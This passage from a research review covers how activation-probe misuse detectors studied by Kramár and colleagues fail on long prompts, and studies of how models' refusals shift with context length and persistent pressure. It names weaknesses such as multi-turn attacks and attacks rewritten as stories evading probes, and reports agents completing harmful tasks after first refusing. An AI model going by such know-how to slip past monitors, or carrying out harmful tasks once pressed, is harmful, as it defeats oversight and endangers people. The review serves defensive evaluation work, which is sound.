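The first three probes do similarly well on short prompts but fail in opposite ways on long ones. A probe that averages over tokens dilutes the evidence. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and every other token scores 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.001 in a prompt of a million. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but in a long enough prompt the other tokens can still outweigh them.

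A MultiMax probe uses the highest score in the prompt, so it can't miss a short passage in this way, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cutoff, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and about 59% of those with 900,000.

Moving the threshold would hardly help the linear probe. Its error rates imply a d' of about 3.4 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones, so it can barely tell long attacks from ordinary long prompts. A separate threshold for long prompts might help the attention and MultiMax probes, since each probe's errors on long prompts were almost all of one kind, either missed attacks or false alarms. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this, and a single pair of error rates isn't enough to tell how well it would work.

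They changed the probes instead. The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest result, which limits both problems. On long prompts, it performed almost as well as an attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

No detector did best on every kind of input. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Using Gemini only for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

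Kramár and colleagues tested detectors only on inputs, and their main results cover one kind of misuse. Their findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini. An operator could copy their test more easily than their probes. This would mean measuring false positive and false negative rates separately for short prompts, long prompts and conversations before relying on a single threshold.

### Refusal over long tasks and conversations

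Length can also change a model's own refusals and, as with a blank image, the direction varies by model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the instructions. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, although the paper is inconsistent about how far, giving 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5's stayed high throughout.

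These changes may not reflect a refusal threshold in the usual sense. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% as the text got longer, and Grok's fell to zero. A model that can no longer follow its instructions may refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Fewer refusals also may not mean that a model is more able to carry out a harmful task. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that some of the extra refusals came from safety training.

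There is much less evidence from real conversations. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, labelled each turn of an 86-turn conversation with an unnamed commercial model. The model mostly gave ordinary answers until about turn 30, and refusals became more common later. But the user had also begun asking more sensitive questions, mainly about the model's provider, and was deliberately pressing it on its contradictions, so the model might have refused the same questions at the start. Lee describes only this conversation and makes no claim about what caused the pattern or how common it is.

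Short conversations seem to have smaller effects. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tested a gate that uses hidden states to determine when to steer a model's replies. The gate activated on 93.0% of harmful prompts presented alone and 89.5% of those that followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates in a single reply and over a whole agent task in eight models. The rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average. Four models refused more over the whole task and four less, but the two tests also used different prompts and tools.

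A refusal may not last when the user keeps pushing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that at first refused a harmful request later carried it out. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 10% of cases or fewer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 47% and Mistral Large 3 in 60%. GPT-4o initially refused 57% of the harmful tasks, but later carried out more than a quarter of those it had refused. An operator who sets a threshold using first replies would count all of these refusals as successes, so tests of agents should run until the task ends.
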